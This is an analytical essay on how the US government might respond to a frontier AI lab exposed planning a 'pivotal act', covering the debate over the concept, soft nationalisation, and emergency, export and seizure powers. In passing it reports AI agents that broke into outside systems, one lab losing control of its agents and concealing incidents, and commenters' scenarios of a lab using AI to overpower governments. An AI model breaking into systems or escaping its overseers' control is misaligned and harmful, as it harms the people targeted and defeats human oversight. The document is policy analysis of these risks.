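# How a government would respond to a frontier AI lab exposed planning unilateral action

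## What a lab would be exposed as planning, and who in the state would respond

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A California Assembly analysis similarly describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Few companies qualify. When four advocacy organisations sued the industry in November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as the "Frontier AI Companies".

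Some people who expect advanced AI to be lethal by default have argued that the first lab to build a very powerful system it can control should use it to stop everyone else's projects, without waiting for a government's permission. Writers on AI risk call such a step a pivotal act. If such a plan came to light before the lab carried it out, the lab's own government could respond in several ways. It could prosecute the staff. It could nationalise the company by transferring ownership of the company or its assets to the state. It could gain more and more control through many separate measures while the shareholders keep their shares (soft nationalisation). Or it could decide that the plan, or the capability behind it, was worth having, and take it over instead of punishing anyone (co-option).

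### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of his ideas, gives his definition as an action "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He kept the definition narrow because researchers are tempted to apply it to whatever they already work on. The entry illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a disaster. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer would not qualify, but running digital copies of human researchers at thousands of times normal speed, so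 that they could solve AI safety without hurry, might.

The association with secrecy, force and acting without a government's consent comes from the examples, since that definition requires none of them. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a leading lab cannot solve the problem by holding back, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leader is able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. In his view, building a weak, safe system does not help, because others can still build a dangerous one. So while only one or a few actors have artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad human-level ability or better), he thinks they must use it for something big enough to stop the rest. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He says he does not advocate this and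 chose it to convey the level of power needed, and that every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of politically acceptable ideas. If he is right about the scale, a government that found any version of the plan would see it as major.

Everyday usage then narrowed to cases like the example. One writer suspects that most people picked the term up from context and never read the definition. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, a page on the volunteer-run reference site AISafety.info, describes the common meaning as a unilateral use of powerful AI to reduce the risk from AI, usually by delaying progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. The page also mentions Andrew Critch, who thinks such plans breed distrust and fuel the race between labs.

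From here on, a pivotal act means an action taken with powerful AI, without outside authority, to stop other AI projects or delay them for a long time. This excludes Yudkowsky's proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which asks states to agree on a shutdown, track all GPUs sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre. The damage might look the same as after a lab's sabotage, but governments would have ordered it under an agreement. The definition also excludes open calls for restraint. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up.

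A lab could plan to sabotage competitors' systems through cyberattacks, physically sabotage their hardware, turn the public and regulators against them through mass persuasion, or use threats to make them stop. Some of these plans look much more criminal than others. Breaking into a competitor's servers is itself a crime, but a persuasion campaign might break no law unless it involved fraud or intimidation.

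### From talk to attempt, and how each comes to light

A plan can be at one of four stages: talk, a written plan, preparation, or an attempt. Exposure is when the state or the public learns of it, whether through a leak, a whistleblower, a subpoena or an incident. The stage matters legally and politically, and it affects how the plan is exposed.

An employee who had heard colleagues discuss a pivotal act could quit and speak publicly about it, though they might take a very long time to do so. NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls* recounts that in September 2026 the Anthropic researchers Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton both quit and then spoke publicly about their fears, but neither accused the company of planning a pivotal act.

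A written plan can become public even if the people who wrote it never disclose it. In April 2026 the press obtained a four-page memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees what she thought of Anthropic, according to Mint's *OpenAI leaked memo slams Anthropic*. That memo was an ordinary commercial document with many readers, so it is weak evidence of how well a lab could guard a paper that five people had seen. More sensitive planning has also leaked, at least in outline. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, relays an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable. A plan could also come out through litigation, since plaintiffs who get far enough in a suit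 can demand internal documents.

At the preparation stage, the lab trains a model for the task, studies the target's systems, and assigns staff and computing power. More people then know about the plan, and some have legal protection if they speak. Under SB 53, a California law of September 2025, whistleblowers can go to regulators or their employer about dangers from a catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Certain developers must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). A state office could therefore have relevant information before any journalist does.

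This route has two weak points. The lab writes its own risk assessment, and a team convinced that its plan would prevent a catastrophe might not list the plan as a possible cause of one. The law, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), also refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", which an employee could struggle to show with a memo about something nobody has built.

After an attempt, a government would see an incident but might not know who caused it. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 give some idea of how long it can take to find out, although those break-ins were not pivotal acts because no human had instructed the agents. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that outside researchers did not say until September that they had evidence OpenAI's agents were behind a cyberattack in May. NPR's *Why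 are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that independent researchers also found incidents that, they say, the company knew about and kept quiet. Lawmakers may not get an answer even if they ask directly. A former OpenAI safety worker writes in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that the company failed to disclose one incident when 31 members of Congress asked. It is unclear how far this applies to a deliberate attempt, because people who meant to do harm would hide the evidence better, but sabotage large enough to stop a competitor would also prompt a much more thorough search.

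The state may learn of a lab's plan long before the public does. US security agencies already study threats to AI data centres, and the public learned of this work only through a leak. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* describes documents that purportedly show the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and local police assessing possible attacks by extremists and foreign-backed groups. The documents concern outsiders, not labs, but the agencies that would investigate a lab's plan are used to working on such threats out of public view. A government that learns of the plan in secret can negotiate with the lab, or take the capability for itself, without explaining its choice to anyone. Once newspapers report the plan, the government will find it much harder to avoid a visible response.

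### Three plans to test

The same three invented cases will serve for the law and the historical parallels.

- **The foreign-target plan.** A lab prepares to disable AI data centres in another country. The victims are abroad, and so is the risk of retaliation, which would fall on the United States and not just on the company. The government might be furious, or it might want the tool.
- **The domestic-target plan.** A lab prepares to disable the computers of competitors in its own country. Here the victims have American lawyers, American shareholders and members of Congress to call.
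- **The contingency memo.** A lab's leaders have a written plan to act only if a rival is about to deploy dangerous AI. They have built nothing. A prosecutor would have the least to work with, though the memo could do the lab plenty of political damage.

### Who would act in the United States, and how fast

No single office is responsible for responding to a rogue lab. The table lists the bodies that would probably be involved. The intervals are rough estimates based on how long such procedures usually take, counted from when each body learns of the plan.

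| Body | What it could do | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Give orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, or under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law for economic measures against threats from abroad | Hours to days |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Assess the capability and the target; suspend security clearances, the government decisions that let a named person see classified information; make a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from government contracts on security grounds | Days to weeks |
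| Commerce Department | Issue an export-control directive, an order restricting who may receive a technology, including foreign nationals inside the country | Days to weeks |
| FBI and federal prosecutors | Search premises and seize devices under a warrant; bring charges | Days for a search, months or years for charges |
| Congress | Send letters, hold hearings, issue subpoenas; pass a law on licensing, a legal requirement to obtain permission before training or releasing certain models | Weeks for a hearing, often years for a law |
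| Courts | Halt the lab's conduct, or the government's, by temporary order; rule on the merits | Days for an order, months or years for a judgment |
| State attorneys general | Sue under state law and seek penalties | Months |

At least one case shows how long a state might take to respond. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the company's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). California's attorney general can also seek civil penalties for breaches of SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Private groups can sue without the attorney general, and Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs also filed their complaint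 in November.

The executive branch would very likely move first. By the time a court or a state government learned the facts, federal agencies might already have changed the situation, for instance by moving the model onto government systems. Congress would have little existing law to apply. The former OpenAI employee writing in DT Next points out that the country still has no comprehensive, binding framework for AI safety.

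Much would therefore depend on who was president. In September 2026 Donald Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that any slowdown only benefits China, NDTV reports. A lab caught preparing to halt its American competitors would be planning the kind of slowdown he objects to. His reaction to a plan that disabled only Chinese data centres is harder to predict.

### No direct case

As of the end of November 2026, there is no publicly known case of a frontier lab exposed while planning a pivotal act. The closest is an episode at OpenAI that employees called the "countries plan", which Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* dates to 2017. Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at the company, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Brockman reportedly had a different idea, which was to make money for the company by setting rival governments, such as those of Russia and China, against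 each other, possibly in a bidding war. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* adds that the company dropped the idea after staff discussed quitting. OpenAI calls this description of the discussions "ridiculous", but former employees stand by it.

This was not a pivotal act, because the reported aim was money, it would not have stopped anyone's AI project, and OpenAI had no powerful AI to act with. The story reached the public in 2026, some nine years after the conversations, and Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed it on the legal site Lawfare as a national-security concern. Because such conversations can go unreported for that long, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no lab has ever discussed a pivotal act. It is somewhat better evidence that no lab has made a large and successful attempt, since other companies would have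 noticed their machines failing.

That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence. Arguments about how governments behave can identify a plausible mechanism, such as fear pushing officials towards seizure, but can't establish how strong it would be against the other pressures on a president. Legal texts define what officials may do, which leaves open whether they would choose to do it. The record of US action against AI companies in 2026 is much closer to the question because it involves the same officials, the same firms and real deadlines, although none of those companies was accused of plotting to shut down its competitors. Older cases of private actors who went ahead alone include real exposure and punishment, but few of those people had a capability that their own government wanted and lacked. Personnel records can show whether safety researchers lost their seats on official bodies after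 a scandal, but seldom why. Exercises and forecasts address the question most directly, but their participants don't face the consequences of the decisions they make or predict.

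## Arguments about how a government would react

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued that a lab does damage by intending a pivotal act, even if it never carries one out. He was mainly concerned with how other labs would respond, so predicting a government's response from his argument requires further steps.

### Fear before anything happens

Critch was replying to the usual argument for a pivotal act, which he says he had heard from dozens of people. He more or less accepts its premises about the danger from other projects, but not its conclusion that the first lab to build AGI should destroy their hardware. He expects a lab to have surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and it could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation, so the lab wouldn't need to use force.

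He thinks the plan would cause trouble long before the lab could carry it out. The lab would need staff who could at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the team grew, its members would worry that colleagues might defect. Staff who left would spread word of the plan. Other labs would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. The lab would feel pressure to act quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

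Much of this probably applies to governments too. Officials could hear of the plan from the same departing staff, and they would have the same reason to distrust the people who made it. But a frightened government can search the lab and take control of what it finds, whereas a competitor can do little except race or guard its machines. A government might also want the capability. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, and objects only to AI labs planning to do it. An official who agreed with him could take the capability from the lab and keep it for the government.

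John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Critch had listed the drawbacks of a unilateral plan without comparing the plan with the alternative. Wentworth doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments to stop AI, because they had not banned gain-of-function research, whose danger is much easier to see. Such research can make pathogens more dangerous. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after counting everyone's reactions. About a year later he conceded that he should lose some credit for his scepticism, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work, but he still saw no ban coming.

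Wentworth gave no calculation for his estimate, and it looks weakest on the risk of exposure. If the lab's government finds out early and intervenes, the plan's chance of success falls to roughly zero. His estimate holds only if the plan stays secret or the lab is too powerful to stop by the time anyone finds out.

Another commenter asked what the lab would do the day after melting the GPUs, arguing that every government would consider it an enemy and that countries would rebuild their chip factories unless something stopped them. The lab would therefore need an AI that could defeat every military, and would probably have to become a government itself or take one over. One reply suggested that AI-driven propaganda could avoid a confrontation, but the commenter answered that propaganda on that scale also amounts to running the world.

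This objection is about what happens after a lab acts, but officials reading a leaked plan could reason the same way. If they saw no plausible way for the lab to get away with it except by resisting or manipulating governments, they would treat a plan against competitors' chips as a plan against the state. According to another comment in the thread, they might then move faster than they did on gain-of-function research, because dangerous pathogens threaten individual people much more than governments, whereas a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government threatens the government itself.

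### Why a state might not tolerate an independent power

*Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson of Stratechery, comes closest to extending Critch's point to states. It discusses a contract dispute in early 2026, in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to cut it off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson builds on that comparison, arguing that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. To the extent that AI is comparable, he argues, the United States cannot tolerate an "independent power structure" that seeks to escape its control. In his view, either the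 lab accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys it or removes its leader.

The economics writer Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, on his blog Noahpinion, starting from the state's monopoly on force. He argues that a state can't enforce laws or keep anyone safe if a private group could defeat it, so he thinks any state will try to seize control of frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Partisanship doesn't explain his view, since he calls Amodei a personal friend and dislikes the administration's style.

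Others objected on principle. Smith quotes Dean Ball, who thought the Pentagon should only have cancelled the contract and publicly explained why. Ball argued that by threatening the company's survival, the Pentagon told every American firm that its property is safe only until the government wants it. Commentators also disagreed about what Thompson was defending. Gruber (2026) read him as arguing against rule by corporations, while Nilay Patel, whom Gruber quotes, called the column a "full-throated case for fascism".

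Ball's objection would not help a lab exposed planning a pivotal act. Anthropic was declining to sell something, which a company can normally do. A lab preparing to wreck other people's computers would itself be attacking private property, and many people who sided with Anthropic would probably side with the government.

As a prediction, though, Thompson's choice between submission and destruction looks too stark. About a week after the break, Smith reported that Anthropic and the military were talking again. By June, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's most capable model, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The government had neither destroyed the company nor removed its leader. Thompson can explain why a state would want control, but a state has many ways to get it. He accepts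 that current models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the US military, so his argument gets stronger as models improve.

### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) describe ways the US government could increase its control over AI labs. They start from the claims that private American labs lead the field, that advanced AI will affect the balance of power, and that the US government prioritizes military and technological superiority. They conclude that the government will tighten its control step by step as security concerns grow. They list thirteen groups of measures, each ranging from light to heavy, and the table gives a selection.

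| Area | Lighter measures | Heavier measures |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and management | Monitoring, inspections, permanent government liaisons inside the lab | Board seats, government appointment of executives |
| Development and release | Reports on milestones and uses | Licences, advance approval of large training runs, bans |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and large clusters | Caps, permits, government ownership of clusters |
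| Staff and research | Security clearances | Travel restrictions, classified research, government employment of key researchers |
| Security | Cybersecurity rules, outside audits | Compulsory isolation of systems, an off switch in government hands |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, a majority stake, a full purchase |

Many of the possible government responses have precedents outside AI. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and acquired a majority stake in General Motors in 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants.

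Cheng and Katzke think a combination of measures will nearly always be enough, because the government has specific goals, such as keeping a capability away from China or getting a model for military use, and can achieve each without owning the company. They call full nationalisation a last resort for several reasons. Officials tend to believe that the United States leads because of private competition, and would not want to lose that competition. Companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth more than $1 trillion each, and their AI labs are closely integrated with their other businesses. A takeover would also hurt shareholders across the economy and face enormous resistance in the courts and Congress.

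One reader objected that all this treats AI as a normal technology. He argued that if the government became very worried about superintelligence, it would get round the legal and economic obstacles and end up with full nationalisation or something practically indistinguishable from it. Cheng replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. He also expected officials to take perhaps three to five years to become as concerned as AI researchers, and to use some of the lighter measures in the meantime.

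Another reader pointed out that most industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling it nationalisation. The thesis is hard to test if every reporting duty counts as soft nationalisation, because almost any government action would then confirm it. A more informative prediction is that the government will use the heavier measures but stop short of a takeover.

Developments since 2024 broadly fit that prediction, although government stakes in companies have become more ordinary than it might suggest. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Trump has since said he considered a stake in Nvidia, and Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that in June Trump floated partial government ownership of AI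 labs. But the government did not have to seize anything, and a small stake gives it little say over what a lab does.

The Cairo Review updated the argument in mid-2026. It expects the government to start by finding out what labs are doing, then attach conditions to training and release, and then bring labs into classified work, with hard nationalisation becoming a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis hits. Four things could push Washington further along this path: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major development that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

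### What exposure would change

These triggers do not include a lab's intentions. Cheng and Katzke likewise assume general worries about security, which build gradually and apply to the whole industry. Exposure would give the government a specific company to act against and, quite possibly, a deadline. It could also raise officials' awareness in a week rather than the three to five years Cheng describes, because an official who had never thought about superintelligence would understand a plan to destroy other companies' computers.

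Exposure would also make the lighter measures less attractive. Milestone reports, incident reports and voluntary testing work best when the lab is honest about what it has built. Officials would doubt what this lab told them and might start to doubt the others. They would probably want their own people on site, custody of the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) and new managers. These measures are all on or close to Cheng and Katzke's list. Exposure might therefore lead the government to adopt heavier measures quickly without leading it to buy the company.

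One of their own scenarios supports the opposite prediction. In it, a biotech startup in 2035 develops an AI technique that makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. The government buys all the company's shares at their current value, puts the staff on the government payroll and bans similar private research. It does this because of the capability alone, since the startup has no hostile plan. If officials would go that far over an accidental discovery, they might go at least as far against a company that had meant to use its discovery. But a frontier lab would be more expensive to buy than a startup and harder to separate from the economy, and replacing its managers would remove much of the danger at a fraction of the cost.

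### Taking over the plan

The government might also see the plan and want the capability for itself. The Cairo Review says the NSA reportedly used Anthropic's model to help find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for future offensive operations, with Anthropic engineers embedded at the agency. The Pentagon had tried to cut the company off months earlier. So a government can threaten a lab and rely on its model in the same year, at least when the model is good enough.

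There is also evidence that Washington will authorise private attacks it previously treated as crimes. Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks* reports that in March 2026 an adviser at the Office of the National Cyber Director said the administration was "not interested in fighting pirates with pirates". But about five months later, on 12 August, Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted companies break into the systems of foreign cybercrime groups and destroy data there. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* notes that federal anti-hacking law had strictly prohibited private companies from carrying out such operations.

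The programme is far from a pivotal act because its companies work for the state, while the lab had planned to act alone. According to Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations*, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing beforehand. Targets must be criminal organisations, so a commercial AI data centre in China would not qualify. The programme also excludes foreign government institutions and groups that a foreign government wholly directs. A company that hits an American system by accident must stop at once and tell the government. Mondaq reads the memorandum as forbidding officials to approve operations likely to kill people or amount to an armed attack, whereas Tom's Hardware says that it only bars the programme's directors from approving them and leaves that authority to a classified annex.

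There are several other reasons to doubt that a government would recruit an exposed lab. People planning a pivotal act want to stop dangerous AI everywhere, so they might refuse to help a state that planned to keep building it. Officials would have to trust a team that had just shown it was willing to bypass them. Other labs would also learn from a public deal that they could win a defence contract by preparing an attack and being exposed. If newspapers had already reported the plan, the target would know about it when the government adopted it.

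The government could punish the lab's leaders and still keep the capability. It could prosecute or remove them, take custody of the model and keep the engineers it needed. This seems more likely than pardoning everyone or destroying a useful system. The government would be most tempted to keep the capability if it learned of the plan in secret, had nothing comparable of its own and disliked the plan's target.

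### What would make the response harsher

A harsh response can mean punishing the people involved or taking control of the company, and the same factor can make one more likely and the other less likely. The clearest example is the state's dependence on the lab. If the armed forces rely on a model, excluding the company hurts them too, so dependence should protect the company from destruction but make officials more determined to control the model and whoever runs it. The Pentagon threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to compel its cooperation. These threats were in tension because the second, as Amodei pointed out, implies that the product is essential.

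Political alignment probably matters a lot under a president who intervenes personally. Noahpinion attributes much of the administration's hostility to Anthropic to the company's reputation as left-leaning. By contrast, the White House allegedly lobbied heavily for Jensen Huang in 2026 after Nvidia's board dismissed him over alleged misconduct, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks after the dismissal, Mint reports. Trump, a close ally of Huang, called him essential to the lead over China. Alleged corporate misconduct is much less serious than a plan to attack competitors, but an executive with that kind of support could expect a more sympathetic hearing than one the president already disliked.

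Evidence that the company's leaders approved the plan would also provoke a harsher response. If a small team had acted alone, the company could dismiss them and hand over the files, and the government could still work with it. If the chief executive had signed the plan, officials could not trust the company's leadership, and Thompson's option of removing the leader would look sensible even to people who found his argument brutal. The response would also depend on how far the plan had progressed, because an idea is less alarming than a trained model with a list of targets, and on the target itself, which determines who would be hurt and who would complain.

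If the plan had a foreign target, these considerations make the government more likely to take control of the lab than to punish it. The government might want the tool, and the victims have little influence in Washington. The main pressure to punish the lab would come from abroad. The Cairo Review says Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon dispute and the engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington won't let a private lab's values override its security claims. Beijing might not believe that the lab had acted alone. If the plan became public, the US government would have a strong reason to punish someone visibly, if only to show that it had not ordered the attack. If the plan stayed secret, the government might well co-opt the lab quietly.

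The domestic-target plan would probably bring the harshest punishment. The government would gain nothing from destroying American computing power, and the attack would damage companies that its own agencies use. Cheng and Katzke expect Washington to refuse to slow AI development without an international agreement that includes China, and this plan would slow only American development. Officials might still keep the model, because the people protecting the other labs would want to know how the attack worked. But even a friendly administration would be unlikely to treat the lab's leaders leniently, since its allies would also be among the victims.

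The response to the contingency memo is the hardest to predict, because there would be no weapon to seize and no damage to repair. Critch's argument applies directly, since the memo consists only of intention. If fear of intentions were enough to make a state act, the memo would provoke almost as strong a response as actual preparation. Capability probably matters more than intention, so a lab with an ordinary model would probably get angry letters, a hearing and perhaps a resignation. The same memo at a lab whose model could plausibly carry out the plan would justify inspectors and security clearances for the staff. A government that already wanted to discipline the lab could cite the memo as its reason even if nobody at the lab had taken it seriously.

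## Emergency, seizure and export powers: how a state could take control

A president who wants to take control of an exposed lab needs a law that authorizes it. US law lets the executive branch direct some of a lab's work, cut off its foreign staff and customers, and exclude it from government contracts. It provides very little authority to take over a company in peacetime because of what its leaders are planning. Congress wrote most of these powers for shortages, foreign enemies or war, and a pivotal act doesn't fit neatly into any of those categories.

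### The Defense Production Act

The DPA was still in force at the end of November 2026, but its main powers were due to expire on 11 December. The original expiry date was 30 September, which a stopgap spending law extended (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. After 11 December, the government could use these powers against a lab only if Congress had extended them again. Congress usually does, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950. But the act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) described a partial government shutdown as possible at the December deadline.

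Some powers and protections would remain if the Defense Production Act lapsed. During the 2025 lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not place new priority contracts but could arguably still place orders under some existing ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the act that never expire, including one that supports government reviews of foreign investment and another that shields companies from liability for obeying orders under the act.

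The central power is in Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation directive can tell a company to stop making something or to stop using a facility for a particular purpose. This may be the most useful part of the act against a lab with an attack model, because officials could order the lab to take the model off its computing cluster. That use would be new, and the lab would probably challenge it in court.

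The Defense Production Act is easy to invoke. The president has to consider the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties keep stretching that definition. According to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defence on 22 October, less than two weeks before the midterm elections. Joe Biden used the act in 2023 to make AI developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. The government can also use it to subpoena documents, which might matter more than any production order in the first week after the lab's plan is exposed.

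These powers have limits. A company can reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, and a lab would argue that a version of its model with the safeguards removed is a different product. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. H.R. 7688, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would also limit such control to one year, extendable by 180 days. Someone who wilfully disobeys faces at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which would hardly deter people who think they are saving the world. The government could ask a court for an injunction, and defying the injunction would be much riskier.

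Companies normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, though the government can cut this to hours in an emergency. A priority order does not transfer ownership. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

### Powers aimed at foreign threats

IEEPA is faster and has much harsher penalties. The president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and forbid transactions involving it. An order can take effect the day he signs it, and banks usually freeze accounts immediately. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

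When the government blocks property, the owner keeps the title but can't use the property without permission. The act allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only against foreigners or foreign countries involved. It also exempts "informational materials", and two federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the Trump administration from restricting TikTok. A lab might claim that its model's outputs, or even the weights, are informational materials, but courts have not settled this.

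In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The administration had argued that the power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them, but the majority disagreed, partly because the Constitution gives taxation to Congress and the act never mentions tariffs. The ruling left intact the power to block property and prohibit transactions. It matters for a lab because a president can't read any power he wants into the word "regulate", and the act doesn't mention running an American company or replacing its board either.

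Courts rarely question whether an emergency is real, so a president might try to find a foreign element in an American plot. Most frontier labs have foreign investors and customers, and some have computers abroad. But the law requires a foreign threat as well as a foreign interest in the property, and a Gulf fund's shares in a lab don't make a plan by the lab's chief executive a foreign threat.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send controlled technology abroad, even without a declared emergency. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, although permanent residents are exempt. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a rule for comment. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial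 review, so a lab would have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

These controls can do much more than their text suggests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it withdrew the models for everyone. A lab planning a pivotal act would be less exposed to this pressure, because it could close its public service, keep foreign staff away from the model, and let its American employees continue. A similar order would slow the lab down, perhaps a lot given how many AI researchers are foreign nationals, but the lab would still have the model.

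### Exclusion from defence contracts

Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the defence secretary and the heads of the military services can designate a lab a supply-chain risk and exclude it from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. They can do this if there is a risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise tamper with such a system. The decision-maker must obtain a risk assessment and a joint recommendation from senior officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. In some cases the defence department can withhold its reasons, and then the lab can't bring an ordinary bid protest.

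The paperwork could take days or weeks if officials were in a hurry. The lab would lose contracts, and contractors might avoid its models to protect themselves, but officials would not gain access to the model or control over the lab. The law is also awkward to apply to an American company, because Congress didn't define "adversary" and seems to have had foreign governments in mind. A lab that had trained a model to break into other people's systems would be a more plausible risk than a supplier that merely refused certain uses, as Anthropic had when the Pentagon threatened to cut it off.

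### Wartime plants, communications and secret inventions

Some statutes let the government take physical possession of a business. In war, or when war is imminent, the president can order military supplies from manufacturers and take over a suitable plant if the owner refuses or won't give the order priority. A section of the Selective Service law, which also applies in peacetime, lets the president seize a plant whose operator refuses to supply goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Both powers could take effect within days of a refusal.

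A data centre is not a typical plant, and model weights are not obviously "articles or materials". Both laws also punish failure to deliver, not dangerous plans, so the government would first have to order something from the lab and be refused. It might do that if it wanted the attack capability for the military, but it would have no reason to order anything if it only wanted the project to stop.

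The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency. To do the same to wire-communications facilities, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war. An aggressive government lawyer could argue that a data centre is such a facility because it sends and receives data over cables. No court has decided whether the Act covers computers used to train AI. If the argument succeeded, the government could close the data centre very quickly, but it would owe compensation if it took control.

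The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an inventor not to disclose an invention if publication might harm national security. Orders usually last a year, and officials can renew them. The power mostly applies to inventions described in patent applications, which a lab with a secret attack model is very unlikely to file. An order also wouldn't stop the lab from using the invention privately.

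### Youngstown and seizure without Congress

If none of these laws fits, the president might claim an inherent power to seize the lab in an emergency. Harry Truman claimed such a power in April 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared that a steel shortage would endanger the troops. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

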